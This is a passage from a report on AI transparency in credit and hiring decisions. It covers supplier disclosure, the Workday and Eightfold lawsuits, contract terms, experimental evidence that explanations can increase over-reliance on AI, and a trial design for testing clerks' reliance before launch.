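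4. Notify the people who rely on the old reasons. Clerks need to know which explanations have changed, and applicants with recent letters need to know if the advice in them no longer works. A provider should tell its business customers before the release.
5. Keep old versions in working order, with their references and explanation software, for as long as anyone can contest their decisions. The retailer also needs the previous version ready to restore if the new one fails.

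## Getting transparency from the software supplier

A company can follow such a release procedure only if it controls the model or if the supplier cooperates. Most businesses buy their software, so what they can tell an applicant depends on what the supplier records and shares with them.

Suppose the retailer rents its credit software from a software company. That company trained the scoring model itself, and it pays a developer such as OpenAI for the language model that drafts the letters. Information can get lost at three points:

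| Link | What the first party knows | What may not get through |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer to software company | Training data, test results, changes to the model | Most details of the training data, and the raw reasoning text if the developer supplies only summaries |
| Software company to retailer | Inputs, model version, prompt, each input's effect on the score | Everything except the score and the letter, if the contract requires no more |
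| Retailer to applicant | Whatever the supplier sent, plus the lending policy | Reasons that the retailer has but leaves out of the letter |

The second link matters most for explaining a single refusal. Even with a full list of the developer's training data, the applicant couldn't tell why the predicted risk was 0.32. The software company has everything it needs to explain the result when it scores the application. But if it keeps only the score and later replaces the model, nobody can reconstruct the reasons.

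The software company may also lack information from the retailer. It doesn't learn who repaid, or how old the applicants were, unless the retailer tells it, so it can test its model thoroughly and still not know how the model treats this retailer's customers.

### What model developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the first link. The index, now in its third edition, scores developers of large AI models out of 100 for what they disclose. Each indicator describes one disclosure, such as the five main sources of a developer's licensed training data. The team asked 23 companies for reports on their own practices and scored 13. It gathered the information itself for the six scored companies that didn't supply a report, and let companies respond.

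The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the 2025 edition changed both the indicators and the companies, so the 17-point fall isn't a like-for-like comparison. Disclosures that individual companies stopped making are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025.

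Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. According to the project's website, the four companies in this group averaged about five times as many points as the others for disclosures about data, computing power and other resources. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into taking part. It doesn't measure what a paying customer could get under a contract.

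None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions will look better than it is, so the retailer should test the model on its own recent files.

### What the standard documents establish

A model card is a short description of a model's purpose, data and test results, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A system card is usually longer and covers a released system and its safeguards. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra serves a similar purpose. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use.

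ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Before issuing a certificate, an outside body checks that the company has set policies, assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, and established a way to find and correct problems. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a model. A buyer should check that the certificate's scope covers the product on offer and ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company has adopted and justifies any it has left out.

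For the declined application, these documents could establish the following:

| Document | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model was less accurate for customers with short histories | Why this applicant scored 0.32 |
| System card | The drafting model sometimes invents reasons | Whether it invented one in this letter |
| Instructions for use | How to interpret a score of 0.32, and when not to rely on it | Which inputs raised this score |
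| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The supplier had a process for managing risks when the auditors visited | Whether the model or the decision was sound |

### Two suppliers and five questions

Microsoft's lead-scoring software and Workday's recruitment software show how much suppliers' public accounts can differ. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. A lawsuit concerns three of the software's features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for current openings.

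The Microsoft column below is based on the product documentation. The Workday column is based on statements to the press in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* and on court filings summarised in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small news site. Workday made those statements while defending itself, so they are claims rather than findings.

| Question | Microsoft | Workday | What a buyer should still request |
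|---|---|---|---|
| What inputs does it use? | The latest sales records | Job qualifications only, and not race, age or disability | A list of every field, including possible stand-ins for protected traits |
| What reasons does it give for each output? | The factors that most influenced a lead's score | A measure of how well the person matches the job | The facts behind each result, and evidence that they produced it |
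| What tests does the company report? | A comparison of each new version's accuracy with the old one's | "Rigorous" tests for harm to protected groups | The results, by group, for the buyer's own applicants |
| How do changes happen? | Retraining every 15 days by default, with automatic publication | Each customer switches features on and configures them | Notice before a new version scores anyone |
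| What can an auditor see? | Automatic publication involves no outside check | Workday successfully resisted disclosing its bias-testing data in court | Access for an independent auditor |

Microsoft's account is more useful for explaining a single score, but a wrong score there usually leads to a lost sale rather than someone losing the chance of a job.

Workday's claim about inputs also doesn't settle the main question. A gap in someone's employment history can look like information about qualifications but also reveal an illness. According to ITPro, the judge refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses such proxies to filter people out.

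### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its software. He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Their remaining claims mainly concern disparate impact, which requires them to show unequal results but not intent to discriminate.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco has made these rulings so far:

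| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday isn't an employment agency but could be liable as an agent of the employers; the claims of intentional discrimination fail |
| May 2025 | People with age claims may receive notice and join the case provisionally; more than 15,000 have since joined |
| July 2025 | Workday must list the customers that use its HiredScore features, which include Spotlight and Fetch |
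| May 2026 | Workday doesn't have to produce its bias-testing data or its customers' applicant data |
| June 2026 | Most of the disputed claims under California law may proceed |

The 2024 ruling only allowed the plaintiffs to pursue the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, though some commentary describes it as a finding that Workday did.

The May 2026 ruling is the most instructive for buyers. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its own content, so the court held that Workday didn't control the applicant data. Attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The supplier therefore has the software and its test results, while the employers have the records of who applied. The plaintiffs need both to show what the software did to applicants.

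According to Bot Mutiny, Workday uses these gaps in its defence in its filings of 10 November 2026. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data from the court process didn't include it. The plaintiffs themselves describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

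Workday treats that similarity as a weakness in the plaintiffs' case, but it also shows how little applicants can learn from a rejection. Without a record from the employer or Workday, they can't tell whether software assessed their applications.

The plaintiffs do have statistics. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast, lawyers describe an expert analysis that found rejection rates for Black applicants more than 18 standard deviations from what the expert expected, and more than 15 for women. Such figures practically rule out chance but don't give the size of the difference. In a simple version of the calculation, if the expected rejection rate is $p$ and a group has $n$ applicants, 18 standard deviations correspond to

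$$18\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$$

extra rejections. With a rate of 80%, that would be 720 extra rejections among 10,000 applicants, or 7.2 percentage points. Among a million applicants it would be 7,200, or only 0.72 points. The cause could also lie in the employers' decisions, which is Workday's position.

The plaintiffs also cite quick rejections at night and at weekends as a sign of automation. That inference is reasonable, but a fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone who lacks a required licence, would work just as fast without AI.

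The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to let them sue on behalf of everyone in the affected groups, potentially millions of people. Workday opposes this and wants the court to dissolve the group with age claims. A hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027.

### The claim against Eightfold

The lawsuit against Eightfold, another supplier of hiring software, is more directly about transparency and doesn't allege bias. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued in January 2026, and the case is now in federal court in northern California. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, they claim that Eightfold collected data about applicants, scored them from 0 to 5 and let employers discard those with low scores, without making the disclosures that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires.

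This law, which requires lenders to name the credit bureau whose report they used, also covers reports for employment decisions. If Eightfold's scores count as "consumer reports", employers would have to tell applicants about the report and get their authorisation, and applicants would have the right to see a copy and dispute mistakes.

The main disagreement is over what Eightfold does. A consumer reporting agency assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it only makes software that lets employers analyse information for their own use. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports that view by comparing the product to database software, whose maker doesn't become a reporting agency just because customers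 store personal data in it.

That comparison holds only if Eightfold adds nothing to the employer's files. The plaintiffs allege that it also used social media profiles, location data and internet activity. Eightfold denies this. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that a spokesperson told Reuters the company uses only information from candidates and employers and does not scrape social media. The company also says its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles. Learning general patterns from those profiles is different from adding facts to one applicant's file, and the court may need evidence of which Eightfold did.

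In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court had not ruled by early October. The CFPB's 2024 guidance that such scores were likely consumer reports is no longer in force.

The result matters to employers because the Act also imposes duties on them. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* notes that companies that use consumer reports have separate duties, which a supplier's promise to cover the costs doesn't remove. A ruling for the plaintiffs would mean these duties had applied all along, including to applicants whom employers had already rejected. The retailer should therefore check now whether it could give a rejected applicant a copy of the score, though the copy might not show how the software calculated it.

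Lawsuits won't always reveal whether an employer used AI. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions that show how an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court settling whether it used AI.

### When secrecy is reasonable

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. For example, a competitor could copy a scoring model using only its exact outputs. The logistic regression from the start of this report has four unknown numbers, $b_0$ to $b_3$, so a competitor could calculate all of them from the exact risks of four suitably different applicants. Larger models can be copied on the same principle, but this takes many more examples.

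This supports withholding the coefficients and the scores with many decimal places, but not the reasons, because an applicant can learn that high utilisation led to the refusal without receiving the formula. In the EU, a supplier's trade-secret claim also has to go before an authority or court, which decides what the applicant may see.

Applicants might also exploit what they learn. A job applicant could copy key phrases from the posting into a CV, and someone who knows that the software checks card balances on the day of a credit application could clear a card just for that day. The retailer can make the latter harder by using average utilisation over six months. Applicants can't easily fake a clean payment record, so keeping that input secret achieves little. If disclosing an input would make it useless, the retailer should ask how well it measured risk before disclosure.

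Security is a stronger argument for secrecy when someone is actively attacking the system. Publishing fraud-detection rules helps fraudsters, and publishing a language model's full instructions can help someone write an application that manipulates it. But an auditor can inspect both without making them public.

Legal privilege can also keep test results from buyers, who can't rely on a test they aren't allowed to see. Companies may test more honestly if opponents can't use the results in court, and the ruling for Workday doesn't suggest that its results were bad. A supplier that wants to keep some tests privileged can commission a separate one for customers.

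A confidential audit resolves most of these objections. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, runs the buyer's files on the supplier's system, and reports the results without revealing the formula. The Workday case includes a limited example of this approach, since HR Dive reports that the customer list was to go to a third-party administrator.

If the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may be reluctant to report problems. The buyer should have a say in the choice and be allowed to see the full findings. The applicant still has to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting the supplier alone.

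### Contract terms a buyer can check

The retailer has the most influence before it signs. It should turn each promise into something the supplier can demonstrate during the sale:

| Contract term | How to check it before signing |
|---|---|
| The supplier lists every input and its source, and says which other companies' models it uses | Compare the list with the data in one real scored application |
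| For each decision, the retailer receives the inputs, score, model version, reference case and reasons | Ask for the complete record of a test application from last month |
| The supplier provides test results by group and at the retailer's cut-off, in a report the retailer may show to auditors and regulators | Read a recent report and ask whether the supplier has withheld any other results |
| The supplier gives 30 days' notice of changes, including changes by the model developer | Ask for the last three notices and compare them with the developer's published changes |
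| The retailer can run old and new versions side by side and postpone the switch | Run 100 past applications on both |
| An independent auditor may test the system under confidentiality | Ask who did this last and what access they had |
| The supplier keeps old versions and logs for as long as someone can contest a decision, and hands over copies if the contract ends | Ask it to rescore an application from a retired version |

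The contract should also specify who holds the data for discrimination tests. If the supplier has no record of applicants' ages and the retailer deletes its records, neither can investigate a complaint of age discrimination. Where the law allows, the retailer can store this information separately from the scoring data and give it only to the auditor.

Small buyers may not be able to negotiate all of these terms. A retailer that can get only one should insist on the complete record of each decision, since it can't correct a false reason in a letter without knowing the real one.

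## Measuring whether explanations lead to justified trust

Even a true explanation backed by the supplier's full records may not help people make better decisions. Suppose a clerk now reviews each recommendation before the retailer acts on it. The clerk sees the score, the recommendation and a list of reasons, and must accept or reject the recommendation. The explanation helps if it leads clerks to make more correct decisions. The retailer can't learn this by asking clerks whether they like the explanation.

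### Trust, use and reliance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, for example by rating "I trust this AI's suggestions" from 1 to 5. Use is how often they accept the system's recommendations. Appropriate reliance means accepting recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that they reject.

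Suppose clerks review 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total accepted | 74 | 90 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 10 = 74 | 72 + 2 = 74 |

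There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a correct decision. With explanations, acceptance rises from 74 to 90, but the clerks make no more correct decisions than before, and they would have got 80 right by accepting everything. A manager who looked only at acceptance would miss this and call the explanations a success.

The result also depends on how accurate the system is:

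$$\text{share correct} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

Here $a$ is the system's accuracy, $u$ is under-reliance and $o$ is over-reliance. If the clerks behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, explanations would raise correct decisions from 78.5% to 86%. With a system that was right 60% of the time, they would lower them from 68% to 58%. So when an experiment uses a very accurate system, better decisions may show only that explanations made people agree with it more often.

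### Experiments before language models

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone in the main comparison saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the model's coefficients. The model used either two inputs or eight.

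People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than others followed those of an opaque model with eight inputs, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates. This was true even in the first experiment, where they said they were slightly more confident in the model's predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

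The researchers invented one of the flats, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. Too much information probably caused this, because the difference almost disappeared in the fourth experiment, when a note pointed out the unusual flats. The participants were members of the public, so clerks who use the same scorecard every day might do better. Even so, the retailer should flag unusual applications instead of expecting clerks to notice them in a table of points.

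In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. About 100 people used each version of the system. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants earned an extra bonus on that task only if their accuracy was above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

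For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence raised this to 89%, higher than people or the AI achieved alone. Adding an explanation that highlighted the words that most influenced the AI gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong.

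Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and choose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

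When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people shown an immediate explanation accepted its choice 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using designs that slowed them down. Across all the questions, the slower designs did not improve results, with 57% of ingredients correct compared with 56%. When the AI was wrong, people without any AI did best, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with the slower designs and 8% with the immediate explanation. Every version with AI included an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the over-reliance the explanations caused. People who reported more trust in the AI tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong.

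### What the meta-analyses add

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also find that explanations are more clearly linked to stated trust than to good decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust across 90 studies.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) reviewed 27 articles about decisions in classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, people using AI with explanations performed slightly better on average than people using AI alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation, such as input shares or counterfactuals, made no significant difference.

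Studies can also measure whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 100 experimental studies and found that the pair did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved performance when people were better than the AI at the task and reduced it when the AI was better.

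In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 standard deviations than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The retailer's clerks would fit this pattern if they got 70 cases right on their own, 74 with the software, and 80 by accepting everything the software suggested.

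In the 2026 analysis, AI that gave explanations was associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. But explanations would have the same effect if they only made people agree more with a better-performing AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and warn that it doesn't establish causes. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

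### Explanations, sources and doubt from language models

A language model usually adds supporting details to an answer whether or not anyone asks for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these details affect people. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither:

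| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Its figures are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although people clicked a link in only 22–28% of cases. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Citations that don't support the model's claims would probably help less, and might reassure readers who don't open them.

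Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when they were consistent. Only three explanations had this fault, and the researchers hadn't planned it, so other features of those questions may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that an explanation can help people reject a wrong answer if it makes the mistake visible.

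Letting people ask follow-up questions about an explanation doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that answered such questions. People who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, accepted more of its good advice but also more of its bad advice. The two effects cancelled out, as in the retailer's example.

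A language model can also express doubt, either in words such as "I'm not certain" or by highlighting the uncertain parts of its answer. According to Kim and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, some ways of doing this improve reliance and others don't. The confidence a model reports has to match how often it is right. If it reports 90% confidence in each of 100 recommendations and only 70 are right, a clerk who believes the figure will check too little. The AI that judged reviews for Bansal and colleagues had this problem, so they had to recalibrate its confidence scores before showing them to anyone.

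### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

People often accept wrong advice because checking it takes as much effort as doing the work themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit from a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The explanation highlighted the AI's route, which went through a wall if the suggested exit was wrong.

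In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, because following a highlighted line took far less effort than solving the maze. When the same route appeared as written directions ("left, left, up"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as often as they did without an explanation. Paying more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, whereas a retailer that pays clerks by the number of files they close would encourage it.

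Errors in business decisions are seldom as obvious as a line through a wall. Suppose the software overlooks an applicant's second credit card and calculates utilisation as 80% instead of 30%. SHAP values would correctly show that utilisation raised the model's score, but they would give the clerk no reason to doubt the 80%. A link from "80%" to the page of the statement that lists both cards would let the clerk find the mistake in seconds.

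The retailer should therefore design the clerk's screen around the mistakes that a clerk can catch. Links to the original documents help the clerk spot wrong data, and a warning that hardly any past customers resemble this one helps with spotting unusual cases. Input shares are more useful to the developer, who can rerun the model, than to the clerk.

### Does disclosing AI use lower trust?

People tend to trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this for tasks ranging from communications and analytics to art, and for people in roles such as supervisor, subordinate and professor. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

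Trust fell regardless of how people worded the disclosure or whether it was voluntary. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that others see the use of AI as less proper. The effect was weaker among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI. The researchers say in an article for the University of Arizona that the effect might fade as AI becomes more common.

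Earlier research on news found a similar effect. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments from the paper "News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less". The experiments are related evidence rather than a replication, because they concern belief in an article, not trust in a colleague or professional.

People in these experiments may have been right to lose trust. If AI-written work contains more mistakes than readers expect, a warning that makes them check it is useful. EU law already settles whether the retailer has to tell applicants that software made a decision about them. The experiments matter more for choices the law leaves open, such as whether to mention that a language model drafted the letter. Saying nothing might preserve some trust, but the retailer would risk losing more if the applicant found out from someone else.

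### What surveys of executives can show

In surveys, most executives say they want explanations. *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (Davison, 2026) reports that 71% of more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers surveyed said they would reject a 99% accurate AI tool that couldn't explain its answers. The article credits its source, a white paper available on Sage's website, both to Sage, which sells accounting software, and to the market research firm IDC. This suggests that Sage commissioned the paper from IDC, although the article doesn't say so.

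The respondents didn't have to give anything up. Suppose the choice is between an unexplained tool that is 99% accurate and one that explains itself but is 97% accurate. In 10,000 entries, the unexplained tool would make 100 mistakes and the explained one 300. Staff would have to catch 200 of the 300, or two-thirds, to match the unexplained tool. In the experiment with meals, people who saw an explanation from the start accepted nearly two-thirds of the AI's mistakes.

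Finance leaders may still have good reasons for their answer. They have to justify figures to auditors, and the fact that software produced a figure doesn't justify it. Respondents also reported that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs. If that estimate is roughly right, an explanation that shortened this work would save money even if it didn't improve any decisions.

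TechTarget's *How to ensure AI transparency, explainability and trust* cites a joint report by IDC and SAS, an analytics software company, based on a survey of more than 2,300 leaders. The report found that 78% of organisations claim to trust AI, while 40% have invested in safeguards to make it trustworthy. TechTarget doesn't say who paid for the report. If both percentages refer to the same organisations, at least 38% claim to trust AI without having invested in such safeguards. Some of them may use AI only for low-risk work, but the others seem to have little evidence for their trust.

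Sage and SAS sell software to the kinds of organisation in these surveys, so they benefit if buyers worry about opaque AI. Such surveys can show what buyers will ask suppliers for. To find out how much buyers value explanations, a researcher would have to watch them choose between real products at real prices, and even that wouldn't show whether the explanations helped them make better decisions with the software.

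### A trial before launch

The retailer can test its explanations on its own clerks before any applicant depends on the result. The test needs cases with known correct answers, and the decision the software would have made with accurate data is a better standard than repayment records. Most people who score 0.32 would repay, so the software can follow the retailer's policy correctly and still refuse someone who would have repaid.

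The retailer can therefore copy old files and plant errors in the data that the software receives, leaving the original documents intact. With the scoring model from the earlier examples, these errors would reverse the decision:

| Planted error | Score shown | Score with correct data | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software uses another person's two missed payments | 0.32, decline | 0.14 | Accept |
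| The software overlooks a second card and uses a start date that an account transfer had reset | 0.32, decline | 0.16 | Accept |
| The software overlooks two missed payments | 0.14, accept | 0.32 | Decline |

The trial could then run as follows:

1. Prepare 50 files, 40 with correct recommendations and 10 with planted errors, and put them in a random order. Include some unusual applicants.
2. Assign clerks at random to one of three screens: the file alone, the file with the score and recommendation, or the file with the score, recommendation and explanation. Comparing only the first and last wouldn't show whether the explanation added anything.
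3. Let everyone practise first. Tell them that the software makes mistakes, but not how many or where.
4. Record each decision, the time it took and which documents the clerk opened. Ask about trust once, at the end.
5. Calculate over-reliance, under-reliance and correct decisions for each screen with a recommendation. Compare the correct decisions with those of clerks who had only the file and with the result of accepting every recommendation.

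The number of clerks matters as much as the number of files, because one careless clerk may miss all ten errors. A rough formula for the number of decisions on planted errors that each screen needs is

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of over-reliance that the retailer wants to tell apart, $m$ is the number of planted errors per clerk, and $\rho$ measures how similar one clerk's decisions are. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish 50% from 30% with ten errors per clerk and $\rho = 0.1$, the retailer needs about 171 decisions per screen, which requires 18 clerks for each. With fewer clerks, it can have everyone use two screens on different files, in random order, and compare each clerk's results between the two.

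The retailer should decide in advance what result would justify a launch. One reasonable standard is that the explanation must increase correct decisions without increasing over-reliance, or save time without making either worse. An explanation with the results in the opening example would not meet this standard, however much the clerks trusted it. Over-reliance of 90% would also be a sign of legal risk, because it suggests that the clerks' review is only a formality.

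One in five recommendations in the trial is wrong, and the real rate is probably much lower. The retailer can put its real error rate into the formula for correct decisions, but clerks who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. After the launch, the retailer should keep adding a few planted files to the normal work and block the software from sending letters about them.

Letters to applicants need a separate test. The retailer could give 200 volunteers a page of facts about an invented customer and a refusal letter to that customer. In half of the letters, one figure contradicts the facts. Suppose 60 of the 100 people with a wrong letter would dispute it, and 10 of the 100 with a correct letter would too. That wording protects applicants better than a friendlier one that 30 people in each group would dispute, even if the volunteers say they trust the friendlier one more.
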